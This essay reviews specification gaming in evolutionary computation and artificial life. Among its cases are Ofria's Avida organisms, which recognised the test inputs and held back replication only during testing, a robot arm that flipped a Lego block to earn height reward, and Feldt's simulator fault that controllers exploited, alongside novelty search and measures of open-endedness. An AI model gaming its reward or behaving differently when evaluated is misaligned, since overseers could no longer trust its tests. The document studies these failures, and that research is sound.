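Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) studied memory in Avida in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*. Their organisms gained energy for each new cell they reached on a path and lost energy for stepping off it. An organism couldn't sense where the path ended, so the researchers thought the best possible strategy was to take one step too many and stop. In one of 50 populations, an organism evolved that did better on paths with right turns by counting 127 steps and then turning back. Both right-turn paths in the experiment happened to have 127 steps after the third turn. The organism got the number from the position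 of one of its own instructions, at site 128 in its genome.

The last case involves a multiplexer, a switch that uses some of its inputs to select which of the others to pass on. Babak Hodjat used this problem to test a system called EC-Star, which evolved a solution that appeared to have too few rules to work. The experimenters expected to find a bug in the scoring, but the solution passed every possible case. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them. Checking every case is practical for small multiplexers. Shahrzad and Hodjat (2015), in *Tackling the Boolean Multiplexer Function Using a Highly Distributed Genetic Programming System*, used an 11-input multiplexer, which has only 2¹¹ = 2,048 cases.

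| Result | Meets the stated requirement? | Works outside the test conditions? | Acceptable once explained? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | Yes | Partly: small faults when hotter or colder, and a 7% loss elsewhere on the chip | Yes as research, not yet as a product | Fragile discovery |
| Evolved radio | Partly: high score, but no stable 25-kilohertz signal | Probably not without a similar signal nearby | No as an oscillator, yes as a sensor | Exploit, for the original request |
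| Elbow-walking robot | Yes | Unknown on a real robot | Probably | Likely discovery |
| Step-counting organism | Yes on right-turn paths | Mostly no | Yes as a case study, no as a general path follower | Depends on the request |
| Small multiplexer | Yes | Yes for all inputs, but perhaps not in other software | Yes | Discovery |
| Thick lens | Yes | Probably, if anyone could build it | No | Exploit |

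The 20-metre lens shows why robustness isn't enough. More optical tests would probably not have exposed the problem, which was that nobody could use a lens that big. In their slides for a 2007 contest, *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies*, Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues describe their approach as replacing the human expert in the design loop with an evolutionary algorithm, but a human expert would have ruled out a lens of that size without being told to.

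The step counter fails outside its test conditions. When Grabowski and colleagues lengthened a right-turn path, the organism turned back before the end. On an unfamiliar left-turn path, it went the wrong way at the first turn. They called its strategy brittle but valued it as an example of how complex behaviour evolves, and Lehman and colleagues list it among "valid" solutions.

In the same collection, Lehman and colleagues treat a similar result as a failure. Neural networks were supposed to learn which objects were poisonous, but food and poison always alternated. The networks that evolved ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. The collection lists this case under misspecified fitness functions, although the step counter also relied on a pattern that the researchers had left in by accident. The likely reason is that alternating avoided the learning that the experiment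 was meant to study, whereas counting steps uses memory, which Grabowski's team wanted to study.

The elbow-walking gait is marked unknown in the table because it evolved in a simulator. Cully and colleagues, however, treated every gait in the map as a prediction. After damage, the real robot tries the most promising gait, measures its speed, updates the map and tries another if necessary. A gait that depended on a simulator flaw would therefore do little harm beyond a failed trial. The robot might still have trouble on its back, since it estimates its speed with a camera, but a gait that needs no feet could be useful to a robot with damaged feet.

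The third question only works if somebody can explain the result, and Layzell couldn't fully explain his ten successful oscillators. When he simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance he expected, they didn't oscillate. In such cases, the requester has to rely on tests alone without knowing which conditions to vary, and few engineers would think to check whether an oscillator still works after a soldering iron is unplugged.

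### Is gaming the same ability as ingenuity?

Whether a result is a discovery or an exploit may depend on what a person wants from it rather than on the search that produced it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues make this argument in *Specification gaming* (2020) about AI systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. This is a good sign for someone developing learning algorithms, because the algorithm found a new way to earn its reward, but a failure for someone who wants stacked blocks.

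Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped Lego block with Move 37, a pivotal move that astonished experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. They attribute the difference to the task specification, which was correct for Go but not for the Lego task. They place such solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable and say there is no objective way to distinguish between them.

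Layzell's experiment supports the claim that the same ability produces discoveries and exploits, since one algorithm with one fitness function produced both oscillators and radios. It also suggests that the specification alone doesn't determine which one evolves. Every run rewarded noise and had computers in the room, yet half the runs produced the oscillators he wanted.

Tests under new conditions can provide some of the objectivity that Krakovna and colleagues find lacking. Anyone can confirm that the step counter turns back too early on a longer path, whatever they think of it. But such tests wouldn't distinguish the thick lens from a practical one, or a flipped block from a stacked one if the reward stayed the same, because those judgements depend on what somebody wanted.

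Some exploits also take little ingenuity. Flipping a block is much easier than stacking it, and returning an empty list is easier than repairing a sorting program. An algorithm can settle on exploits like these because it is too weak to find the intended solution. Even the radio may be less impressive than it sounds, because the sensitive inputs it needed were common among the circuits that failed to oscillate.

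Krakovna and colleagues warn that correct specifications become more important as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. Whether a better algorithm settles on a loophole depends on which solution scores highest. A steady 25-kilohertz oscillator with a strong signal would have beaten Layzell's radios on every part of his fitness function, so a better search might have found one instead. A better search for lenses would have kept the 20-metre design unless another scored higher, and the specification didn't require that other design to be thinner.

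## Did researchers delight in exploits, and why?

Artificial life researchers welcomed some exploits and tried to prevent others. Bird and Layzell wrote up a failed oscillator as a new kind of sensor, and Ray deliberately bred creatures whose parts flew off and came back. But Sims repaired his simulator, and Taylor and Massey stopped tests that made their physics engine unstable. The largest source of evidence on which reaction was more common is Lehman and colleagues' collection of anecdotes. It clearly shows that researchers loved telling these stories, but it also suggests that they were mostly suspicious, confused or annoyed when they first met an exploit, and that they usually fixed the fault.

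### Where the stories came from

The idea for the collection began at Michigan State University, where Jeff Clune was a doctoral student. In Software Engineering Daily's *Digital Evolution* (2018), an interview with the three lead authors, he recalled that people presenting at lab meetings often mentioned something funny that had happened while they were setting up an experiment. After one especially good story from Clune's supervisor, lab member Elizabeth Ostrowski suggested writing the stories down. Around ten years later, Clune, Joel Lehman and Dusan Misevic sent a call for anecdotes to digital evolution mailing lists. Anyone whose story they selected became a co-author, so most of the accounts come from people who worked on the experiments.

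The organisers sorted the stories into four categories. The last column counts the headed entries in each, some of which contain several stories.

| Category | What happened | Example | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | High scores went to something the experimenter did not want | Carbon atoms stacked on a single point | 5 |
| Unintended debugging | Evolution made use of a fault in software or hardware | A game player that won by crashing its opponents | 6 |
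| Exceeded expectations | A legitimate solution was better or stranger than expected | A usable table, after professional designers had said computers could not invent one | 8 |
| Convergence with biology | The result resembled something in nature | Programs that doubled their entire genome | 8 |

Exploits fall mainly in the top two rows, which contain 11 of the 27 entries. Lehman and colleagues use the phrase "surprises and delights" for evolution's clever solutions that researchers had not considered or had thought impossible. They call exploits frustrating, though often entertaining. The word "delight" appears only once in those 11 entries, in a story about geology. It describes how the experimenters felt about very high scores before an expert told them the results were absurd.

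The collection is a poor guide to how often researchers reacted with amusement or annoyance. Clune remembered asking for "amazingly hilarious events", so someone who had lost a month to a tedious bug, or had found one alarming, had less reason to reply. The organisers then chose their "greatest hits" for an article arguing that evolution is creative. Both steps favoured amusement over annoyance, so the annoyance that still appears in the collection is stronger evidence of how researchers reacted than the amusement is.

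Researchers can also misremember these stories. Clune told Software Engineering Daily that he wanted first-hand accounts because you don't know "if the fish has gotten a lot bigger" in stories told over beers. In the same interview, he described one game as Connect Four, but the written collection describes it as five-in-a-row ticktacktoe. Students in a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin had entered programs in a contest on an infinitely large board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

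Lehman and colleagues also say that the phenomenon is "nowhere to be found" in the academic literature, which is an overstatement. Sims, Thompson, and Bird and Layzell had published at least some of their surprises or warnings, and other researchers had published the geology and aircraft cases described below. These earlier accounts are useful because nobody wrote them for a collection about creativity.

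### Organisms that stopped for the test

Clune says that one story launched the whole paper. It came from his supervisor, Charles Ofria, who was studying how organisms evolve to cope with high mutation rates. Ofria used Avida, whose organisms are self-copying programs that run faster, and so reproduce faster, if they perform certain computing tasks. He wanted to measure how much organisms gained from being robust against harmful mutations, without the effect of the tasks getting in the way. He therefore tried to prevent any mutation from speeding up replication:

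1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and ran the mutant alone in a test environment.
2. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.
3. Otherwise, the mutant stayed in the population.

Replication rates should have stopped rising, and at first they stayed constant, but then they started to climb. Ofria was confused until he discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop replicating, so they did not appear to replicate faster than their parents. In the main population, where the inputs varied, they performed their tasks and reproduced quickly.

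Ofria changed the test so that its inputs were as random as those in the main population. This helped, but replication rates still rose because organisms evolved that performed a task only some of the time. A mutant that performed it half the time had a 50% chance of passing. That was enough because the system tested organisms only after a mutation, so the exact copies of a mutant that passed could benefit from the task without being tested. Ofria eventually succeeded by tracking replication rates down each family line and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

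He was studying evolution and had no product to deliver, but the exploit still interfered with his work. He needed replication rates to stay level, so he kept changing the rule until they did.

### A brake that worked too well

Robert Feldt, a software engineer at Chalmers University of Technology, was interested in fault tolerance. One way to make software more reliable is to run several versions of a program at once, so that the majority can outvote any version that fails. This works only if the versions fail in different situations. Feldt (1998) proposed using genetic programming to produce the different versions and tested the idea on a system for stopping aircraft.

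*Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) describes the system in more detail. An aircraft on a runway hooks onto a cable attached to two drums of tape. A program sets the brake pressure on the drums and adjusts it after every 10 metres of cable. The aircraft must stop within 335 metres, and the pilot must not experience more than 2.8 times the force of gravity. There are also limits on the forces in the cable and on the hook. A simulator tried each program on 25 combinations of mass and speed and added up penalties, so a perfect program would score zero.

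The requirements covered aircraft with up to 88.1 million joules of energy. To stop one in 335 metres, the brakes must apply an average force of at least

force = energy / distance = 88,100,000 J / 335 m ≈ 263,000 newtons

which is roughly the weight of 27 tonnes. No control program can avoid this, however clever it is.

Feldt expected evolution to need many generations, but as Lehman and colleagues tell it, nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. This made him suspicious. When he found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, he examined the simulator. In their version, the programs produced forces too large for the computer to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero and the simulator calculated that the aircraft and pilot were under no strain.

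*An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (Feldt, 2002) gives a different explanation. The programs returned "not-a-number", a special value that computers use for the results of impossible calculations such as zero divided by zero, and the simulator did not handle it correctly. This older explanation accounts for the perfect scores better. An aircraft with no braking force would have rolled past the 335-metre limit, which carried a heavy penalty. But a check of whether not-a-number is greater than a limit always comes out false, so the simulator may never have registered a violation.

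The two accounts also differ on the setting. In the collection, the system is on an aircraft carrier. Feldt co-wrote the collection, so even a first-hand account that others have checked can change over twenty years.

When Feldt found the fault, he fixed it, checked the simulator for others and restarted the experiment. His 1999 description of the experiment does not mention any of this. By 2002 he saw the episode as useful, because the algorithm had in effect helped him debug his software. He built a tool that evolves test cases for programs and shows programmers behaviour they have not seen before. He noted that a person still had to identify the fault in the simulator. This was easy because the exploit had spread through the whole population, so tracing a single program revealed it. According to Lehman and colleagues, other researchers later recognised his work as an early contribution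 to search-based software engineering, which uses optimisation methods to build and test software.

Feldt also quotes Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, who wrote in 2002 that bugs offer glimpses of evolution's creativity. Bentley saw no conflict between enjoying an exploit and preventing it. He described the unwanted solutions as "each result fascinating, and each prevented by the addition of another constraint". Sixteen years before the collection appeared, he regretted that nobody published them.

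### Experts who wanted an answer

Other exploits disappointed people who had hoped to use the results. William Punch, a computer scientist at Michigan State, worked with physicists who wanted to find a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cages called buckyballs. The physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms served as the fitness function. The algorithm found arrangements with very low energy by putting all the atoms in the same place.

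The physicists were irritated and asked why the genetic algorithm had violated the laws of physics. Punch's team asked why the physics model had not caught the problem. The physicists patched their model and the team tried again, but the new results broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

Marc Schoenauer, a French computer scientist, had a similar problem in a project on oil prospecting with F. Mansanné, a doctoral student, and the French Petroleum Institute. Prospectors set off an explosion near the surface and record the echoes from below. The task is to work out how fast the waves travel through each part of the ground, which indicates its structure. Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification*, describe two ways to score a candidate map of the ground:

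- The slow method simulates the explosion and compares the simulated echoes with the recorded ones.
- The fast method, called semblance, uses the candidate map to process the recorded echoes into an image. If the map is correct, the reflections in the image line up horizontally.

The geologists considered semblance more robust, and it needed about a tenth of the computing time. The team tried it first, with what Schoenauer and Sebag call "disastrous results". The team had generated the echoes from an artificial map, so they knew the correct map, and some of the evolved maps scored better than it did. This is unusually clear proof that the fitness function was misspecified. Experimenters normally have to argue that a high-scoring result is wrong, but here they could compare its score with the correct map's.

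Schoenauer and Sebag say that a first-year geophysics student would have rejected these maps, and conclude that evolutionary algorithms "lack common sense". Common sense would exclude, for example, a layer where waves travel slowly between two where they travel very fast. The team eliminated the absurd maps by alternating the scores, using semblance for five to ten generations and then the slow method for two to five. The best results had an average error of about 12%, and less than 5% over three-quarters of the map. The geologists found this very encouraging.

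The team published the failure in 1999 as a case of evolution debugging a fitness function. Experienced practitioners already had a saying that if a fitness function contains a bug, the algorithm will find it. Schoenauer and Sebag warned that researchers usually take the fitness function as their starting point and often never discuss it, although it may rest on common-sense assumptions that are not built into the algorithm. They hoped that engineers would think about this before starting a run.

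### Did the reaction depend on the purpose?

As one might expect, some people who studied evolution welcomed exploits, and some who needed a product resented them. Ray was delighted with his parasites, while Punch's physicists walked away. The developers of NERO, a video game released in 2005, also had to treat an exploit as a defect. Players train robots that evolve during the game, and are encouraged to build walls so that the robots learn to go around them. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls. A little-known bug in the software that ran the game made this possible, and the developers had to find a way to block it.

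Ofria's experience does not fit, because he was studying evolution and still had to stop the exploit. A useful comparison is a 2008 study by Ofria, Clune, Misevic and others that let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rates. Most people expected evolution to find the best rate for long-term progress. Instead, selection switched mutations off, because most mutations are harmful in the short run. That would have halted an engineer's search for better designs, but these researchers published it as a finding about natural selection.

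Both projects were about evolution, and several of the same people worked on both. They differed in whether the unwanted behaviour answered the researchers' question or prevented them from asking it. This also explains why someone with practical aims might welcome an exploit, such as a company or government that wants to find and close its loopholes. In a 2004 talk called "Evolving the Bad Guy", the complexity researcher Eric Bonabeau recommended evolving loopholes deliberately. According to notes on the talk in Boing Boing (2004), candidates would earn their fitness by finding and exploiting weaknesses in a set of rules, such as the tax code. Interconnected (2004) also lists frequent-flyer programmes and healthcare.

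Researchers also sometimes made the opposite mistake and dismissed a discovery as a fault. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, was working with a simulation called Aevol, in which organisms can secrete a substance that benefits all their neighbours. He and his colleagues let secretion evolve while it only slightly reduced the secreting organism's fitness, then made the reduction larger. Most populations quickly lost the genes for secretion, but a few always kept them, even when the researchers repeated the second stage many times. Frénoy found that these populations' secretion genes overlapped with genes the organisms needed to survive, so a mutation could rarely remove one without damaging the other. He assumed this was an uninteresting quirk of the software, but his colleagues told him at a lab meeting that overlapping genes exist in nature and that biologists do not fully understand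 how selection acts on them.

Carole Knibbe, one of Aevol's developers, nearly missed a result in the same way. Her doctoral project was going badly, and she told the bioinformatician Laurent Duret that her only clear finding, that genome size depended on the mutation rate, was trivial. Duret pointed out that no model had predicted this for the noncoding parts of the genome. The finding led to a new line of research.

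These researchers were not looking for wonders in every odd result, but the collection sometimes presents a program's limits in a flattering light. Krcah's simulated creatures sometimes had small body parts with no obvious function, such as a fin on the back of one swimmer. The fin remained because his mutation procedure could shrink or move a body part but never delete one, so a part that had become a hindrance survived at the minimum size. Lehman and colleagues explain this clearly, but they list the case as "digital vestigial organs" under convergence with biology, when they could equally well have listed it as a side effect of how Krcah wrote his software.

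### Why did people enjoy the stories?

One explanation is that artificial life researchers liked emergence. Hayles, in *Narratives of Artificial Life*, notes that what emerges is often something the programmer did not anticipate. People who judge a system by its ability to surprise them might enjoy an exploit more than others would. This fits Ray, who set up Tierra to produce things he had not planned. But Clune told Software Engineering Daily that he had heard similar stories from people in reinforcement learning and other parts of machine learning, and Feldt and Schoenauer were working on engineering problems. A liking for emergence can't explain why so many people outside artificial life were amused too.

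The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich's work suggests a related explanation. He studied artificial life researchers at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico in the early 1990s, and interviewed Langton and Ray, among others. As Hayles reports, many of the people he spoke to thought of a simulation as a "world", complete and closed, with its own low-level laws. Helmreich was interested in how they understood life, but their view also affects how one sees exploits. If a program is a world, then anything it permits is one of that world's laws, and the concept of a bug hardly applies. Interconnected makes much the same point in an aside in its notes on Bonabeau's talk, that what counts as a loophole in a constructed system is a feature in nature.

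This helps explain how Ray could treat the rules of his operating system as physics and chemistry. It doesn't apply to Sims, Feldt or Punch's physicists, because they were imitating something outside the computer and could compare their simulations with it.

In his book *Silicon Second Nature*, Helmreich also argued, much more broadly, that researchers built their own culture's ideas about gender, kinship, race, economics and religion into their artificial organisms. Masoud Yazdani, a professor of digital media, summarises the argument in a favourable review, *Scientists who need to get ALife* (Times Higher Education, 1999). Ray read an early draft of the book and strongly disagreed. He replied that Helmreich had not tried to understand the researchers and had fitted them into a political story he had brought with him. For example, Helmreich had discussed old associations between the word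 "seed" and semen, but according to Ray he never learned what Ray meant by the word.

Ray's complaint applies to exploits as well. Researchers who call an exploit "mischief" or "cheating" are probably joking. The joke doesn't show how seriously they took the fault, and what they did next is better evidence of that.

A third possibility is that researchers needed the stories to win respect. Lehman and colleagues say that biologists and others often dismiss digital evolution because "it is only a simulation". Practitioners respond with anecdotes like these, and Lehman and colleagues published the collection partly to give the anecdotes more authority. Hayles described the same pressure in the 1990s, when artificial life was a new field competing with established ones and critics could object that any result might be an artefact of the simulation, with no bearing on nature. She argued that this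 was one reason some researchers insisted their programs were really alive, since living things are worth studying for their own sake.

The need for respect explains why the organisers published the stories as examples of creativity, but it is a much less convincing explanation of what happened in the laboratory. A brake controller that disrupts its simulator with an invalid number is the sort of artefact critics had in mind, and a researcher hoping to impress biologists would have been wise to keep quiet about it. The collection's case to biologists depends much more on other stories, such as Frénoy's overlapping genes.

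The simplest explanation is that the exploits did no serious harm. Feldt's aircraft existed only in a simulator. Nobody in the collection reports an injury or a large financial loss, and the worst result was the end of Punch's collaboration. Most artificial life researchers also had no customers to let down. Hayles mentions their joke that the field was a solution in search of a problem. So people could repair a fault and then laugh about it, as Bentley described. Ease of repair seems to have mattered less, because Ofria needed several attempts to fix his experiment, and his story inspired the collection.

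Exploits were harmless, so people felt free to laugh at them. In Software Engineering Daily, Misevic offered a reason why people found them funnier than ordinary bugs. He said exploits usually show that researchers have overcomplicated a problem and missed a simpler way to meet its stated terms, so the researchers are laughing at themselves. He also warned that researchers who are not careful about what they ask for will end up with "funny stories" but not necessarily the results they wanted.

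Low stakes are therefore the explanation that best fits the evidence, and the need for respect explains how the stories later appeared in print. The collection can't prove this, because it contains no exploit that seriously hurt anyone to compare with the harmless ones. The harm to the researchers' own plans does vary, and their annoyance roughly follows it. Punch's physicists lost the result they wanted and left. Schoenauer's team called their first results disastrous, but found a repair and continued. The failure in the mutation-rate study was itself worth publishing, so its researchers lost very little.

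### What would settle the question?

Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them. They add that a more expensive study could compare the answers with physiological signals recorded while people work. This would show how common surprise is, which their collection cannot do. But surprised researchers can be pleased or furious, so a survey would also have to ask how they felt and what they did.

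A better study would sample projects instead of calling for stories, so that it included projects in which nothing strange happened. Old emails, laboratory notebooks and saved versions of the code could show what the researchers had expected, how quickly they fixed a fault and whether they left it out of their paper. To test whether a taste for emergence explains the delight, the study would need to compare artificial life laboratories with engineering groups that had run into similar faults. To test whether low stakes explain it, the study would need to include some exploits that had been costly or dangerous.

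Reading the 58 submissions that the organisers rejected would be a much easier first step. If those contained more irritation or alarm than the 32 published ones, the selection would have made researchers look more cheerful about exploits than they were.

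## If fitness functions can be exploited, why not evolve without one?

Repairing a fitness function gives evolution a new score to exploit. Krcah replaced one measure of jumping with another and got somersaults, and Ofria had to rewrite his rule several times. One alternative is to stop scoring candidates against a goal. Ray did this in Tierra because he thought fixed fitness functions limited evolution's creativity. In the 2000s Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist at the University of Central Florida, and his student Joel Lehman, who later led the collection of anecdotes, gave another reason. They argued that scoring candidates against a fixed objective can prevent a search from ever reaching it, even when the objective is exactly what the experimenter wants.

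Lehman and Stanley were concerned with deceptive scores, which would be highest for the right result but lead evolution into a dead end on the way. This is a different problem from an exploit like the empty list, where the wrong program got a perfect score. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares deceptive scores to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To escape, you first have to push your fingers together, which looks like the opposite of progress. Similarly, if a two-legged robot is scored on distance, the early winners are the ones that fall the furthest, and falling further probably doesn't lead to walking. Sims's toppling creatures had both problems, because they got high scores without walking and there was little selection for legs.

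### From an alien face to a car

Stanley came to this view through Picbreeder, a website he and his students had built for breeding pictures. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* (2019) describes how it worked. Visitors saw 15 similar images and typically picked the one they found most interesting. A small program resembling a neural network had drawn each image. The site mutated the chosen program into 15 new versions, which drew the next set. Stanley didn't intend the site to produce anything in particular. The National Science Foundation had rejected his grant application for it, saying its objective wasn't clear.

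In 2007 Stanley found an image on the site that looked like an alien's face, and began breeding from it to get more alien faces. By chance, the round eyes moved lower and started to look like wheels. He kept breeding from those images and ended up with a sports car. He thought he might never have got there if he had set out to breed a car. Somebody who always picked the most car-like image would have had no reason to choose an alien's face. When Stanley traced the ancestry of other striking images, he found that nearly all of them had come from pictures of something completely different, which he thought of as stepping stones.

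The car is only an anecdote, since nobody had tried to breed one directly for comparison. Picbreeder also depended on people's taste, even though it had no fixed goal. Still, the experience made Stanley suspicious of goals in general. Woolley and Stanley cite Picbreeder in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* as one reason to ask whether setting an objective exacts "a subtle price".

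### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley wanted an algorithm that could collect stepping stones without human judges. They had no way to calculate how interesting a behaviour was, so they rewarded how new it was. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, presented the method at an artificial life conference. Novelty search keeps the usual evolutionary loop and changes only the score:

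1. Test each candidate and describe its behaviour in numbers. For a robot in a maze, the numbers are the coordinates of the place where it stops.
2. Compare this behaviour with those of the current population and of an archive, which stores earlier behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared.
3. Find the k most similar behaviours and average their distances from the new one.
4. Let the candidates with the highest averages reproduce, and add a behaviour to the archive if its average is above a threshold.

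The score of a candidate x is therefore

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15, but a smaller number makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose that k is 3 and a robot stops in a crowded corner, 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours. It scores 2. Another robot stops in an empty corridor, 20, 25 and 30 units from its neighbours, and scores 25. The second robot is more likely to reproduce, even if its corridor leads away from the exit.

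The archive discourages the population from returning to places it has already visited. Without the archive, robots could abandon one corner and later earn a high score for going back to it.

Novelty search would fail if candidates had endless trivial ways to be different, but Lehman and Stanley argued that the task usually limits what a candidate can do. Walls limit where a robot can stop, and thousands of different neural networks may lead it to the same spot. Lehman and Stanley also evolved their networks with NEAT, a method that starts with small networks and gradually adds parts, so simple behaviours tend to come first. After a two-legged robot has fallen over in every simple way, it can do something new only by staying upright for longer.

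### The maze experiments

The first test used a simulated robot with six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacles and four that showed the direction of the goal. The robot had 400 time steps to get through a maze. Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with an ordinary fitness function, which was 300 minus the robot's final distance from the goal. As a check, they also tried giving robots random scores. Everything else stayed the same, and each run tested up to 250,000 robots.

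| Maze | Novelty search | Closeness to the goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, with dead ends near the goal | Solved in 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard, where robots must first explore places further from the goal | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

In the medium maze, novelty search tested an average of 18,274 robots before finding a solution, compared with 56,334 for the ordinary fitness function. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than scoring at random. Robots collected in dead ends close to the goal in a straight line, and any robot that turned back to look for another route lost points.

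Both scores used only the robot's final position, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But Lehman and Stanley chose to describe behaviour by position, and the task was to reach a position. In their 2011 paper, they tested how much this choice mattered. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because it treated robots on opposite sides of the goal as identical. Recording 200 positions along each robot's path greatly increased the number of possible behaviours, but performance was similar to using only the final position. Even a grid that distinguished only four final locations was enough to solve the maze consistently. The description could be very rough or very detailed, as long as it distinguished places that might lead somewhere different.

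Lehman and Stanley then tried a simulated two-legged robot, which had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, and those from the distance score averaged 2.88 metres. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best from the distance score travelled 6.8 metres. More than 40% of the runs that rewarded distance ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps.

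These experiments show that a reasonable objective can be a bad guide, but Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty is generally a better one. Novelty search doesn't reward improving a solution after finding it, so they suggest using an objective to refine its results. Later methods combined novelty with objectives, including the one Cully's team used to build its map of gaits.

Surprise search rewards candidates for behaving differently from what a simple model predicts based on earlier generations. In the hardest maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), objective-based search succeeded in none of 100 runs, novelty search in 48 and surprise search in 67.

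### Robots that wandered off

Novelty search avoids one kind of exploit because it doesn't score creatures on a task they could cheat at. But it still scores them on novelty, which Lehman and Stanley describe as a "proxy for stepping stones". Evolution can therefore satisfy the proxy without producing any useful stepping stones.

In a maze with two missing walls, robots could leave and travel across the empty space outside, where a slight change of direction brought them somewhere new. They could keep earning high novelty scores without learning to get around walls. Novelty search solved this maze in only five of 100 runs, compared with nearly every run when the walls were in place.

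This novelty score was misspecified by the definition used for fitness functions, because it gave high scores to robots that Lehman and Stanley didn't want. They had expected the problem and removed the walls to test for it. The ordinary fitness function did no better. They also noted that a robot could keep reaching new points long after solving the maze, and that a human observer would find this "underwhelming".

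Novelty search doesn't protect against faults in a simulator either. One of the jumpers that exploited Sims's collision bug would probably have scored very well for novelty, and its descendants could have scored again by flying in other directions. Removing the fitness function altogether doesn't solve this problem. In Ray's earlier system, Tierra, the creature 72etq had no task and still evolved a way to get extra processor time.

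### Does digital evolution keep producing anything new?

Lehman and Stanley suggested that open-endedness could simply mean the continual production of novelty. Earlier artificial life researchers had set a higher standard, because random mutation constantly produces new programs and most are useless. The philosopher Mark Bedau worked with Norman Packard and others on statistics that count only the innovations that last.

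Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, attach a counter to each component of an evolving system. In an artificial world, a component is a genotype, meaning one particular version of the genetic code. In the fossil record, it is a family of related species. The counter aᵢ(t) is the length of time that component i has existed so far, and it drops to zero if the component dies out. If D(t) is the number of components alive at time t, then

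total activity A(t) = Σ aᵢ(t)

mean activity = A(t) / D(t)

If three genotypes have lasted for 10, 4 and 1 time steps, their total activity is 15 and the mean is 5. If the oldest dies out and a new one replaces it, the total falls sharply. High mutation rates produce plenty of diversity but little activity, because most new genotypes soon disappear.

A genotype can also survive through luck. Bedau and colleagues therefore ran a neutral version of each artificial world, with the same mutation and reproduction rates, but where genotype had no effect on survival. Activity in the neutral version can't come from adaptation, so it provides a baseline.

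They compared the fossil record with two artificial worlds. Evita contains self-copying programs like Tierra's, and Bugs contains simple agents that look for food on a grid. Total activity tended to rise over time in the fossil record but not in either artificial world. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, went on to define three classes:

- Class 1 has no adaptive activity.
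- Class 2 keeps producing adaptive innovations, but its diversity stays within a limit.
- Class 3 also keeps producing them, and its diversity grows without limit, so total activity does too.

They applied the classes to Echo, a world built by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. They thought Echo was an especially promising candidate for complex evolution, but it lacked the unbounded growth they found in the fossil record.

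These results suggest that removing the fitness function isn't enough to make evolution open-ended, but they are less direct than they look. Evita's designers kept the system simple by banning parasites, which had produced much of Tierra's variety. Genotypes are also hard to compare with whole families of species, and Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family in the fossil record was there because it was well adapted. Still, Lehman and Stanley wrote in a 2011 review of the field that Tierra and similar systems all struggled to keep producing novelty.

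Geb, an artificial world, passed Bedau and colleagues' test for unbounded evolution but didn't seem to approach nature's diversity or complexity. Its creatures hadn't exploited the test, because the test's counters only measured the population and didn't affect which creatures reproduced. But a researcher who kept adjusting an artificial world until it passed could easily end up with one that met the definition of unbounded evolution but was still disappointing.

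Stanley, Lehman and others later tried to keep evolution going by letting the problems evolve too. Their 2019 system POET evolved two-legged robots alongside the obstacle courses they had to cross, and sometimes moved a robot to another course. Quanta Magazine describes one robot that crossed flat ground by dragging its knee. It was moved to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to walk upright, and was much faster when it returned to the flat course.

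### New to whom?

Bedau's statistics don't depend on whether anyone finds an innovation interesting. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) include an observer in their definition of open-endedness, which they wanted to cover any system that produces a series of artefacts, such as designs, programs or strategies. They call a system open-ended if an observer finds its artefacts both novel and learnable.

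The observer makes predictions. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artefact number T after seeing the first t artefacts, and let E stand for the average over chance events. The two conditions are:

- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ for which E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for any t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Suppose someone who has seen ten aircraft designs predicts the twentieth with an error of 2 and the fortieth with an error of 3. The later design is harder to predict, as novelty requires. If seeing 30 designs reduces their error for the fortieth from 3 to 1, they are learning.

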